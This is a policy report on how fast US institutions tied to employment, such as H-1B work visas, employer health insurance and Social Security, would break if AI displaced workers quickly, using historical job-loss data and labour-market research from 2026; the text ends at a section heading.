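# Which Job-Linked Institutions in the United States Would Break First if AI Displaced Workers Quickly

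## How American benefits are tied to jobs, and what it means for one to break

In the United States, much more than wages depends on paid jobs. Most people under 65 get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. Workers qualify for unemployment benefits, Social Security and Medicare through jobs on which they or their employers pay tax. Some foreign workers are allowed to live in the country only while a particular company employs them. Lenders look at earnings before approving a mortgage, and state governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages and what wage earners spend.

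Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, as opposed to resignation or dismissal for cause. Artificial intelligence could displace many people quickly. As of December 2026, national figures show no such wave, and nobody knows whether one will come. This report asks which job-linked institutions would break first if it did. An institution is job-linked if it relies on people's employment to decide who qualifies, to bring in money, or both. Of the seven that matter most, some would last only weeks in such a wave and others would last years.

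### How the ties arose

Nobody planned these links as a system. Congress, employers and wartime officials added them piece by piece between the 1930s and 1990.

The Social Security Act of 1935, passed during the Depression, set up a federal pension for retired workers, financed by a tax on wages that employers and workers share. The act also pushed states to create unemployment insurance by taxing employers and forgiving up to 90 percent of the tax in states that ran their own schemes. Every state had enacted one by 1937. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, followed in 1965 and is also partly funded by a payroll tax. In all three programmes, people earn benefits through past work, and taxes on other people's current jobs help pay for them.

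Health insurance became a job benefit during the Second World War. Employers had taken an interest in their workers' health since the late 1800s, but formal coverage dates from the war years, according to *The Shifting Landscape of Employment-Based Health Benefits* (2026) from EBRI, a research institute that studies workplace benefits. The federal government had frozen wages, so companies short of staff competed by offering insurance, which officials did not treat as wages. In the 1950s Congress made the arrangement permanent by excluding employers' premium payments from workers' taxable income. A worker who pays income tax at 22 percent, plus the worker's share of payroll tax, keeps about $700 of a $1,000 raise, while $1,000 that the employer spends on premiums buys $1,000 of insurance. Zack Cooper, a health economist at Yale, told Becker's for its article *Has the health coverage-employment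 decoupling moment arrived* that the result was "a historical accident" and that "nobody would design it this way".

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 then set national standards for private pensions. It also overrides most state law on workplace benefits, including health plans. EBRI suggests that these uniform rules partly explain why large employers still offer health coverage. The share of people under 65 with employer health insurance stayed near 70 percent from 1970 to 1989 and was 61 percent in 2024, so the link between jobs and coverage has weakened but persists. Forecasts that employers would abandon coverage after the Affordable Care Act of 2010 proved wrong. Only 49 percent of employers offer it, but large firms employ about two-thirds of workers, and 80 percent of private-sector workers are eligible.

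The Revenue Act of 1978 added section 401(k) to the tax code, which let workers put part of their pay into a retirement account before tax. Employers adopted these plans during the 1980s. Under a traditional pension, the employer owes the retired worker a monthly sum for life. A 401(k) is an account in the worker's own name, so after a layoff the deposits stop but the worker keeps the savings.

The modern tie between a job and the right to remain in the country dates from the Immigration Act of 1990, which created the H-1B visa. According to FWD.us' *The H-1B Visa Program* (2025), the visa is for jobs that generally require at least a bachelor's degree, and an employer must usually sponsor the applicant and file a petition with the immigration agency. The worker's legal status therefore depends on one company's decision to keep a job open.

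Household credit and state budgets also depend on jobs, although neither has a founding statute of this kind. Banks ask for pay stubs because most borrowers repay out of wages. States tax incomes and sales because these are large sources of revenue, and both shrink when people lose their jobs.

### The seven institutions

Employment can determine who qualifies for an institution's benefits, through a current job or a work record, and it can also fund the institution. During mass layoffs, a state government funded by taxes loses revenue just as more residents need its help. An employer's health plan loses members but also stops paying for their care, so it can stay solvent while thousands of people lose its coverage.

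Counts of people with employer health insurance vary with the definition. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Health Insurance Coverage Bulletin* (2026) puts the number covered at some point in 2024 at 181.3 million, which matches the 53.8 percent of the population in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*. *What Are the Recent Trends in Employer-Based Health Coverage?* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, gives a lower figure of 165.6 million because it counts only people under 65 who had coverage in March 2025. The best number for a study of layoffs is the 160.1 million people covered through a current employer, which the Labor Department had to estimate because the underlying survey does not separate current from former employers. Of those people, 83.9 million are the workers who hold the policies. Each policy covers nearly two people on average,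 so ten layoffs among policyholders put about nineteen people's coverage at risk.

Visa numbers are less certain. FWD.us, which campaigns for more immigration, estimates that the country has as many as 730,000 H-1B workers, with 550,000 dependents. The government's estimate for September 2019 was 583,420. The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, objected in *First Time DHS Estimates Total Size H1B population* that this figure was either far too low or badly explained. By any of these figures, H-1B workers hold less than half of one percent of American payroll jobs, so work visas are by far the smallest of the seven.

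The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* estimates that 185 million people paid payroll tax for Social Security (old-age, survivors and disability insurance, or OASDI) in 2025.

| Institution | What it provides | How many people it covers | What employment supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visas | The right to live in the country and work for a sponsoring employer | Up to 730,000 H-1B workers and 550,000 dependents, by the estimate of FWD.us, plus holders of other work visas | Eligibility |
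| Employer health insurance | Medical coverage for workers and their families | 160.1 million through a current employer in 2024, by the estimate of the U.S. Department of Labor | Both |
| Unemployment insurance | Weekly payments for a limited time after a layoff | Nearly all of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs | Both: past wages set eligibility, and a payroll tax on employers pays |
| Household credit | Mortgages, car loans, credit cards | Most adults | Both: earnings win approval, and wages repay the debt |
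| State and local budgets | Schools, police, roads, and a share of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes | All residents, about 338 million | Money |
| Retirement accounts and company pensions | Savings or a monthly income in old age | About half of private-sector workers at any one time, and most government employees | Both |
| Social Security and Medicare | Monthly payments to retired and disabled workers and to survivors; health insurance from age 65 | 185 million paid in during 2025 and 70 million drew Social Security that December, according to the Social Security Trustees | Both |

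The rows overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. A laid-off engineer on an H-1B visa may have a family on the company health plan, a 401(k) and a mortgage, and will have paid into Social Security. FWD.us estimates that H-1B holders own 300,000 homes.

### Three ways to break

"Break" can mean several things, and a ranking of the seven depends on which one a reader has in mind.

Loss by rule happens when the rules end a person's benefit or status along with the job, although the institution is working as designed. The same engineer's legal status is an example. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the current regulation. After a layoff, the engineer keeps legal status for up to 60 consecutive days, or until the authorised stay runs out if that is sooner,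 but the 60 days do not include permission to work. Under immigration-agency guidance that Temple University reproduces for its foreign staff, a worker may be able to keep that status if a new employer files a petition in time. Without a petition or some other legal ground to stay, the engineer has to leave. The Department of Homeland Security has proposed abolishing the 60 days, which would require these workers to leave as soon as their employment ends, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). Public comment on the proposal closed on November 10, 2026, and the 60 days apply unless the department issues a final rule.

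According to Shen, the department created the 60-day period in 2016 so that skilled workers could look for another job and employers could recruit people already in the country. That works when other companies are hiring. If AI removed the same kind of job across a whole industry, thousands of people would start their 60 days at about the same time and find few sponsors. The rule would still operate as written, with the same deadline an engineer faces after losing a job in a boom, but it would no longer serve its purpose. A definition of breaking that required a cash shortfall would miss this failure, because legal status doesn't depend on a fund that could run out.

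An institution fails operationally when it has the money, or can get it, but cannot process claims and applications in time. In early 2020 about 200,000 Americans a week were filing new claims for unemployment benefits. Around the start of April, as businesses closed for the pandemic, about six million a week were. Congress had just voted extra money for the unemployed, but state offices lacked the staff and computer systems to handle thirty times the usual volume, and many people waited weeks for a first payment.

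An institution fails financially when it cannot pay all it owes from its own income and reserves, even if it can still pay part of it. Social Security is the best-known institution expected to fail this way. Its Trustees report that in 2025 the programme cost $160 billion more than it took in and covered the difference from its trust fund, the government account that holds its dedicated taxes and any surplus. They expect the reserves to run out in 2034. Payroll taxes would still come in every month after that, but the programme could pay only part of each benefit.

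The three kinds of failure also need different remedies. Money fixes a financial failure almost at once. It helps much less with an operational failure, because a state cannot train claims staff or replace old software in two weeks. Preventing a loss by rule may cost the government very little, but someone with the authority has to change the rule.

### How much time each one has

The same three measures apply to every case at each of three speeds of job loss. The slowest is 2 percent of payroll jobs over ten years, and the fastest is 10 percent within a single year.

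The end of a job can start a legal time limit. For an H-1B worker, it is at most 60 days. Employer health insurance can stop sooner, on the last day of work or at the end of that month, but a federal law called COBRA lets most former employees of larger firms buy the same coverage for up to 18 months at their own expense. About 4.2 million people had COBRA coverage in 2024, according to the Labor Department. Unemployment benefits last 26 weeks in most states. Social Security has no deadline that starts with a layoff.

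The next measure is the time until the money runs out:

**months to financial failure = reserves ÷ (monthly outgoings − monthly income)**

Suppose a state's unemployment fund holds $6 billion, pays out $500 million a month and takes in $400 million. It loses $100 million a month and can last 60 months. Then a wave of layoffs cuts payroll tax income to $350 million a month and raises payments to $850 million. The fund now loses $500 million a month and can last only 12 months. Income fell by an eighth and payments rose by 70 percent, but the fund's remaining life fell by four-fifths because the monthly loss started small and grew fivefold. If income matches or exceeds payments, the formula gives no date of failure.

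The formula treats the gap as constant, which it seldom is. Social Security's reserves were $2,561 billion at the end of 2025. At that year's annual shortfall of $160 billion, they would last 192 months, or until the end of 2041. The Trustees' date is 2034, more than seven years sooner, because the number of beneficiaries is growing much faster than the number of workers and a shrinking reserve earns less interest. An unemployment fund may instead last longer than the formula predicts. Benefits stop after a set number of weeks, so payments fall even if the people who were receiving them have not found work. The result is therefore a first estimate, and it leaves out borrowing, which only some institutions can do.

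The same calculation works for a household, with savings in place of reserves and bills in place of spending. It is useful for mortgages and credit cards, where the family usually runs short of money long before the bank does, but it doesn't apply to visas.

The last measure is who can repair the institution, and how fast. The Department of Homeland Security created the 60-day grace period by regulation and could lengthen it the same way, without a vote in Congress. NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), an index entry for the proposed rule, lists a publication date of September 11, 2026 and a comment deadline of November 10, so the comment period alone is as long as the grace period. If the department began an ordinary rulemaking on the day of a mass layoff, the first people to lose their jobs would run out of time before it finished, and the department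 would have to invoke an emergency exception to help them.

Social Security, by contrast, has years of reserves, but only Congress can change its taxes or benefits. Its costs have exceeded its non-interest income every year since 2010, and Congress has not closed the gap. The Trustees warn that waiting until 2034 would mean much larger changes, spread over fewer generations. A long reserve therefore protects an institution only if someone uses the time to fix its finances. An institution with a few months of money may be in less danger than one with eight years of money if its finances can be fixed much faster.

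The seven cases are ordered roughly from the shortest time limit to the longest, starting with work visas and ending with Social Security and Medicare. The conclusion covers whether this order holds at each speed of job loss.

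## How fast AI could remove jobs, and how fast jobs have disappeared before

Which institution breaks first depends partly on how quickly jobs disappear. Three illustrative cases cover a wide range of speeds. In the slow case, 2 percent of American payroll jobs, about 3 million, disappear over ten years. In the recession-speed case, 6 percent, or about 10 million, disappear over two years. In the fast case, 10 percent, about 16 million, disappear within one year. None of the jobs return in any of the cases, and nobody has worked out how likely each case is.

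The figures are net of ordinary turnover, which is large. In a typical month of 2025, American employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people and hired more than 5 million, while over 3 million workers quit. The slow case removes about 27,000 jobs a month. Employers could do that without layoffs by not refilling fewer than one in a hundred of the jobs people quit. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also treat pace as crucial, because if demand for a skill fades gradually, some of the people who have it retire and newcomers choose other fields.

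In the fast case, about 1.3 million jobs disappear each month, more than attrition could absorb. People also quit less often when jobs are scarce. Quits fell from nearly 3 million a month before the Great Recession to about 1.6 million a month in 2009, so employers who want a smaller workforce in a bad year have to lay people off.

### Past job losses

The Great Recession is the model for the recession-speed case. Employers cut 8.7 million jobs between January 2008 and February 2010, with losses close to 800,000 a month in the worst part of early 2009. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent when the recession began in December 2007 to a peak of 10.0 percent 22 months later. Payrolls did not regain their old level until May 2014.

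Job losses in spring 2020 were larger and faster than in the fast case. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April, and unemployment jumped from 3.5 percent in February to 14.8 percent in April. But nearly four in five unemployed people that April were on temporary layoff, and more than half of the lost jobs were back by October. The episode is good evidence of how a sudden wave of layoffs affects claims offices, but much weaker evidence of how a year of permanent losses would affect a trust fund or mortgage lenders.

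Manufacturing lost jobs more slowly and never got most of them back. Factory employment fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in early 2010. Part of that fall was the "China shock", the job losses in places where Chinese imports competed with local industry. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates those losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers.

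| Episode or case | Jobs lost | Share of payroll jobs | Time taken | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China shock, 1999–2011 | 2.0–2.4 million | Just under 2 percent | 12 years | About 15,000 |
| **Slow case** | 3 million | 2 percent | 10 years | 27,000 |
| All manufacturing, 2000–2010 | 5.8 million | 4 percent | 10 years | 48,000 |
| Great Recession | 8.7 million | 6 percent | 25 months | 350,000 |
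| **Recession-speed case** | 10 million | 6 percent | 2 years | 400,000 |
| **Fast case** | 16 million | 10 percent | 1 year | 1.3 million |
| March–April 2020 | 22 million | 14 percent | 2 months | 11 million |

The historical rows overlap because many of the factory jobs disappeared during the Great Recession. The China shock was smaller and slower than the slow case, but it did lasting damage to the towns it hit. A loss of 2 percent over a decade is therefore mild on average but can be severe in particular towns. The fast case has no real precedent after the 1930s, because the only larger loss reversed within months.

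### What happened to the workers

Most displaced workers eventually find another job, usually a worse one. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, linked Pennsylvania workers' earnings histories to records of their employers. Over the long term, workers with long service who left distressed firms lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings. The losses began before the workers left, perhaps because failing firms cut hours and pay first. They depended more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry than on age or sex. Because the estimate covers only workers with long service, it is probably too high for the average layoff.

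Workers displaced in the Great Recession had a similar experience. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State and found that lower hourly wages caused most of the lost earnings. Wages dropped at displacement and recovered slowly. Only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid everyone more than its rivals did.

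Any institution that runs on wages is affected when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs, an effect that a count of lost jobs doesn't include. An accountant who loses an $80,000 job and later takes one at $60,000 no longer counts as unemployed, but pays a quarter less in payroll tax and qualifies for a smaller mortgage.

Whole regions can recover while the people who lost their jobs do not. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed American workers and the places hit by Chinese imports from 2000 to 2019. After 2010 those places regained more jobs than they had lost, although the share of residents with a job stayed depressed. Almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there, outside manufacturing. Most former factory workers stayed in the labour force and in the same towns, without fully making up their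 lost earnings. A 2026 version of *Places versus People* cites studies that found slower earnings growth among comparable workers in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom.

A state can rebuild its budget by taxing newcomers, but their wages don't pay a displaced worker's mortgage or restore that worker's health coverage.

An older precedent is closer to AI because a machine took over one office occupation across the country. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied telephone operators, who held one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had automated with those that hadn't yet.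 Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but it did not reduce employment among later generations of young women, who found other clerical work and service jobs. However, women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

The operators' case is reassuring about future workers, but AT&T's changeover took about twenty years, closer to the slow case than to the others. The clerical jobs that the next generation took instead are also among those most exposed to AI.

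### How AI losses could differ from a recession

In a recession, firms cut jobs because customers are buying less. Output, profits and share prices fall along with employment. The Federal Reserve can lower interest rates and Congress can spend more, and as customers return, firms hire again. A firm that cuts jobs because software does the work can produce as much as before, so a recovery in sales gives it little reason to rehire.

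Output may therefore rise while employment falls. Dynan and colleagues examine budget scenarios in which the economy grows faster over thirty years with 2 percent or 6 percent fewer workers. The most severe tier of the *Economic Policy Framework* from Anthropic (2026), the AI developer, combines record output with unemployment at levels never before sustained. The framework also cites economists' models in which output doubles and wages collapse. Wages can fall in a growing economy because an employer has no reason to pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same task. If machines could do nearly every task, people would have few other tasks to move to.

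Job-linked institutions would then run short of money while the country grew richer. Payroll taxes would draw on a shrinking share of the economy. As Anthropic notes, the United States taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, so a shift from wages to profits lowers the share of national income that the government collects. Faster growth would offset some of the lost revenue. A family with shares in a 401(k) might see its balance rise in the year it lost its health insurance, whereas in 2008 jobs and share prices fell together. The institutions might therefore fail in a different order than they would in a recession.

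AI job losses might also be spread more widely than losses from factory closures, because they could follow occupations found in every town, such as bookkeeping and reception work. Factory closures took a large share of the jobs in particular towns, and people did not simply move away. *Places versus People* found that migration into and out of trade-exposed areas stayed depressed through 2019.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measured the share of people employed in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers would struggle to find comparable jobs. The share ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten of them. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois,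 where universities and government offices employ many clerks. It is below average in San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco.

Because vulnerable workers are spread evenly across the country, layoffs among them would not cause the collapse in tax revenue in most towns that followed factory closures. But a laid-off receptionist could not escape the problem by moving, and unemployment claims would rise in nearly every state in the same months. Exposed workers as a whole tend to live in denser labour markets, so if layoffs reached programmers and analysts, big cities would be hit hardest.

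### Who holds the exposed jobs

A million layoffs among restaurant workers would affect these institutions very differently from a million among office workers. Researchers usually measure an occupation's exposure to AI by estimating the share of its tasks that AI could do or help with. Manning and Aguirre use ratings of which tasks a language model of GPT-4's generation could help a worker do twice as fast. Office and administrative support workers score 0.525, the highest of any major occupational group, and managers and professionals score 0.400. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models can do far more, so the ratings probably understate exposure. They also aren't forecasts of layoffs, since a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may lose work or win more clients.

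Exposed occupations also have better benefits than most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026) reports how many private-sector workers took part in their employers' plans in March 2026.

| Private-sector occupation | In the employer's health plan | In a workplace retirement plan |
|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 70 percent | 78 percent |
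| Professional and related | 56 percent | 70 percent |
| Office and administrative support | 52 percent | 60 percent |
| Production, transport and material moving | 51 percent | 54 percent |
| Sales and related | 33 percent | 43 percent |
| Service | 23 percent | 23 percent |
| All private-sector workers | 46 percent | 52 percent |

A million layoffs spread evenly across the private sector would remove about 460,000 workers from their employers' health plans. A million layoffs among managers and finance staff would remove 700,000, and a million among service workers would remove 230,000. Each policy covers about 1.9 people on average nationally, so the number of people whose coverage is at risk ranges from roughly 440,000 if service workers are laid off to 1.3 million if managers are. Service workers, such as restaurant and hotel staff, bore much of the job losses in spring 2020, so that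 episode is a poor guide to how many people would lose insurance in a wave of office layoffs. The manufacturing decline is a better guide because factory and warehouse workers have nearly the same coverage as office clerks.

Income tax revenue is even more sensitive to the loss of high-paid jobs. Under 2026 federal rates, a single person who takes the standard deduction owes about $3,800 on a $50,000 salary and about $13,200 on $100,000, so losing the better-paid job costs the Treasury more than three times as much. States with progressive income taxes have the same problem to a lesser degree. Work visas are tied even more closely to exposed jobs, because most H-1B workers have computer-related jobs.

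Higher-paid workers usually have more to fall back on. Manning and Aguirre, of the AI policy institute GovAI, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 percent of the workforce. It weights four things equally: workers' savings and other liquid wealth minus unsecured debts, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, how dense their local job markets are, and what share of them are under 55. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity.

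Marketing managers and web developers score near the top of the index. The 1.7 million general secretaries score 14 out of 100, near the bottom, and the 2.5 million office clerks score 22. The low-scoring group also includes 156,000 eligibility interviewers, who determine whether people qualify for government programmes. States might process claims faster in a crisis if they replaced these workers with software that worked, but if they cut the staff before the software was ready, they would have fewer people to handle a surge in claims.

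The workers best able to cope with a layoff tend to be those whose layoffs would cost institutions the most. A marketing manager with a year's savings can keep paying the mortgage, but still leaves the employer's health plan and stops paying payroll tax. A secretary pays less tax and is more likely to miss a loan payment or need Medicaid within a few months. Layoffs among professionals would therefore reduce public revenue first, while layoffs among clerks would lead sooner to missed loan payments and greater need for public assistance.

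Manning and Aguirre's index also rests on studies of past layoffs, in which the rest of the economy was still hiring. This weakness matters most if AI displaces workers quickly. An analyst's skills transfer easily to many occupations today, but they would be worth much less if AI reduced demand in all of those occupations at once. The index covers occupations on average, so it misses differences between workers, such as web developers who have no savings.

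### The labour market in late 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Fiscal Times). Revisions lowered the totals for September and October by another 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because the labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000 that month. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent.

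Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that almost everybody who wants a job already has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire. An ageing population and lower immigration would shrink the labour force with or without AI, so the national figures cannot settle the disagreement.

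Payroll figures so far rule out the faster cases. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month over the year before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). The worst month of 2026 was February, when payrolls fell by 156,000, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That is less than half the monthly rate of the recession-speed case, and payrolls rose by 214,000 in March. The slow case is much harder to rule out, because a loss of 27,000 jobs a month would be smaller than the usual revisions to the payroll figures.

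More detailed data show a change among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread displacement. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

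The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and it persists when the economists exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. They do not call it a causal estimate. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

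Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in the government's household survey. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. Their unemployment rate was no higher than the usual summer peak, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

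The findings are compatible because a graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a site manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. The 10 percent growth in less exposed jobs suggests that some young people are moving into other work, much as the generation after the telephone operators did.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and very little from people leaving their jobs. Someone who never gets a first job has no employer health coverage to lose, usually lacks the work record needed to claim unemployment benefits, and seldom has a mortgage. But neither that person nor an employer pays payroll tax on the missing wages. A long hiring slump could therefore weaken Social Security's finances before layoffs became unusually common. It would also weaken the kind of recovery seen in places hit by Chinese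 imports, where much of the recovery came from young people taking their first jobs.

### Forecasts of much higher unemployment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu's results for the summer of 2026 do not support this.

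The sceptics disagree with Amodei for different reasons. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and argued that AI increases the demand for labour. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting, and that firms used it as an excuse. His argument is about past layoffs, so it doesn't rule out large losses later. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. All four men have financial interests in AI, but they disagree about its effect on jobs.

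In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, or 4.0 percent of a labour force of about 172 million. If everyone who lost a job kept looking and nobody found one, unemployment would reach about 6 percent in the slow case, 10 percent in the recession-speed case and 13 percent in the fast case. The low end of Amodei's forecast therefore roughly matches the recession-speed case. The high end would require losing about 28 million jobs, far more than in the fast case.

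Some people would give up looking for work, and the official unemployment rate would not count them. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points while the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4. Unemployment of 6 percent could therefore accompany job losses on the scale of the Great Recession.

Unemployment was 4.2 percent when Amodei spoke and slightly lower eighteen months later, so the predicted rise did not happen in the first part of the forecast period, which runs to May 2030. In the Great Recession the rate rose five points in 22 months. At that pace, unemployment could stay near 4 percent through 2027 and still reach 10 percent by then.

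## Work visas that end soon after the job does

At any of these speeds, foreign workers would be the first to face a legal deadline. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). H-1B holders may work only for an employer that has petitioned for them, so a layoff ends their right to work immediately, though they may stay in the country for up to 60 more days.

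### From layoff to deadline

The grace period starts the day after employment ends. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) usually treats the last day for which the employer paid wages as the end of employment, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*.

If an employer announces job cuts on Monday, November 2, 2026 and pays a software engineer's wages through Friday, November 6, Saturday is day 1. Weekends and holidays count, so the deadline, day 60, is Tuesday, January 5, 2027. If the engineer's authorised stay ended on December 15, the deadline would be that day instead. The employer has to notify USCIS that the job is over and offer to pay the engineer's fare home.

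A new employer has to file its own petition by January 5. Before filing, it needs the Labor Department to certify a statement about pay and working conditions, which can take seven working days. Allowing for the holidays, the engineer needs an offer by about December 18, six weeks after the last day of pay. The engineer can usually start work once the new employer has properly filed the petition, without waiting for approval, according to Boundless' *DHS Proposes Ending 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B and Other Foreign Workers* (2026).

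Notice periods can add time. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and some technology firms keep people on the payroll for those weeks after their work stops. It is not entirely clear whether this moves the deadline. The immigration law firm Manifest Law (2026) notes that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposal to abolish the grace period does not define the last day for someone on severance pay or paid leave.

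Some laid-off workers "wrongly assume" that they have to leave within 60 days, according to USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*. The agency has since archived that page as out of date, but the regulation is still in force. An application filed in time can extend the authorised stay past day 60, as the law firm BAL noted in *Reminder* (2024).

| Choice | What has to happen by the deadline | Right to work |
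|---|---|---|
| New sponsor | Another employer files an H-1B petition | From filing, or from the requested start date if that is later |
| Spouse's visa | The worker applies for dependent status | Depends on the spouse's visa |
| Student visa | A school admits the worker, who applies to change status | Limited |
| Visitor status | The worker applies to change status | None |
| Green card | The worker files the final application, if a place is available | After USCIS issues a work permit |
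| Departure | The worker leaves | None until a new employer's petition succeeds |

Applying for visitor status gives the engineer more time but can delay a later petition from a new employer. According to Shen, USCIS cannot decide that petition until it has approved the change to visitor status.

USCIS can also shorten or refuse the grace period, and it decides whether to do so only when it reviews a later application. The engineer may therefore spend December interviewing without knowing whether the agency will honour all 60 days. DHS rarely shortened or refused the period until recent months, but refusals have become more common, according to *United States* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen. Another firm, Fredrikson, says immigration lawyers have reported that the government sent laid-off workers notices to appear in immigration court, the first step towards deportation,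 even after a new employer had filed on time. The lawyers give no count, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are.

### Families and people waiting for green cards

An H-1B worker's spouse and children have H-4 dependent status, which ends when the worker's status does. Some spouses have work permits, mainly those whose partners are far along in the green card process. These spouses may keep working during the grace period, but after it the household can lose their income as well as the worker's. The family's employer health insurance may have ended by then.

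The families with the most to lose have often been in the country longest. Congress limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country, and Indian applicants can wait more than a decade. In the meantime they stay on H-1B visas, which are extended beyond the usual six years. Jeff Joseph of Manifest Law says many workers who rely on the grace period have mortgages and children in American schools.

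Laid-off workers usually keep their place in the green card queue. Since DHS rewrote the rules in 2016, a worker with an approved green card petition can generally carry the original date over to a new employer's petition. But the new employer often has to restart the application process, which includes testing whether qualified Americans want the job. A firm that has recently laid off people in the same occupation has to consider them first. Google and Amazon both paused these applications during the layoffs of 2023, which also delayed workers who kept their jobs.

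People near the end of the green card process have more protection. Once the final application has been pending for 180 days, the applicant can change employers without starting over if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation. A programmer can easily meet that condition when one software company fails, but would find it much harder if software companies stopped needing programmers.

### Graduates with a running total

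Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign graduates of American universities work in their field for up to 12 months, plus 24 more after a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). About 294,000 people were on OPT in the 2024–25 academic year.

Under federal student-visa rules, a graduate may be unemployed for up to 90 days during the first 12 months and 150 days over the full 36 months. The count begins when the work permission does, even if the graduate has not yet found a job. Someone whose permission began on July 1, 2026 and who started work on September 9 has already used 70 days. If laid off the following February, that person would have 20 days left.

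This is the only visa limit that a hiring slump can trigger without layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found such a slump among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. An American graduate who cannot get a first job can move home and keep looking, or work in a shop, but a foreign graduate has 90 days to find work related to the degree. The government publishes no regular count of graduates who use up their 90 days, so nobody can say whether the number has risen since 2022.

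The programme may shrink before AI affects it much further. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), which DHS proposed in October, would charge $70,000 for a graduate's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. The department says the fees would combat fraud and protect American workers.

### When every likely sponsor is cutting the same job

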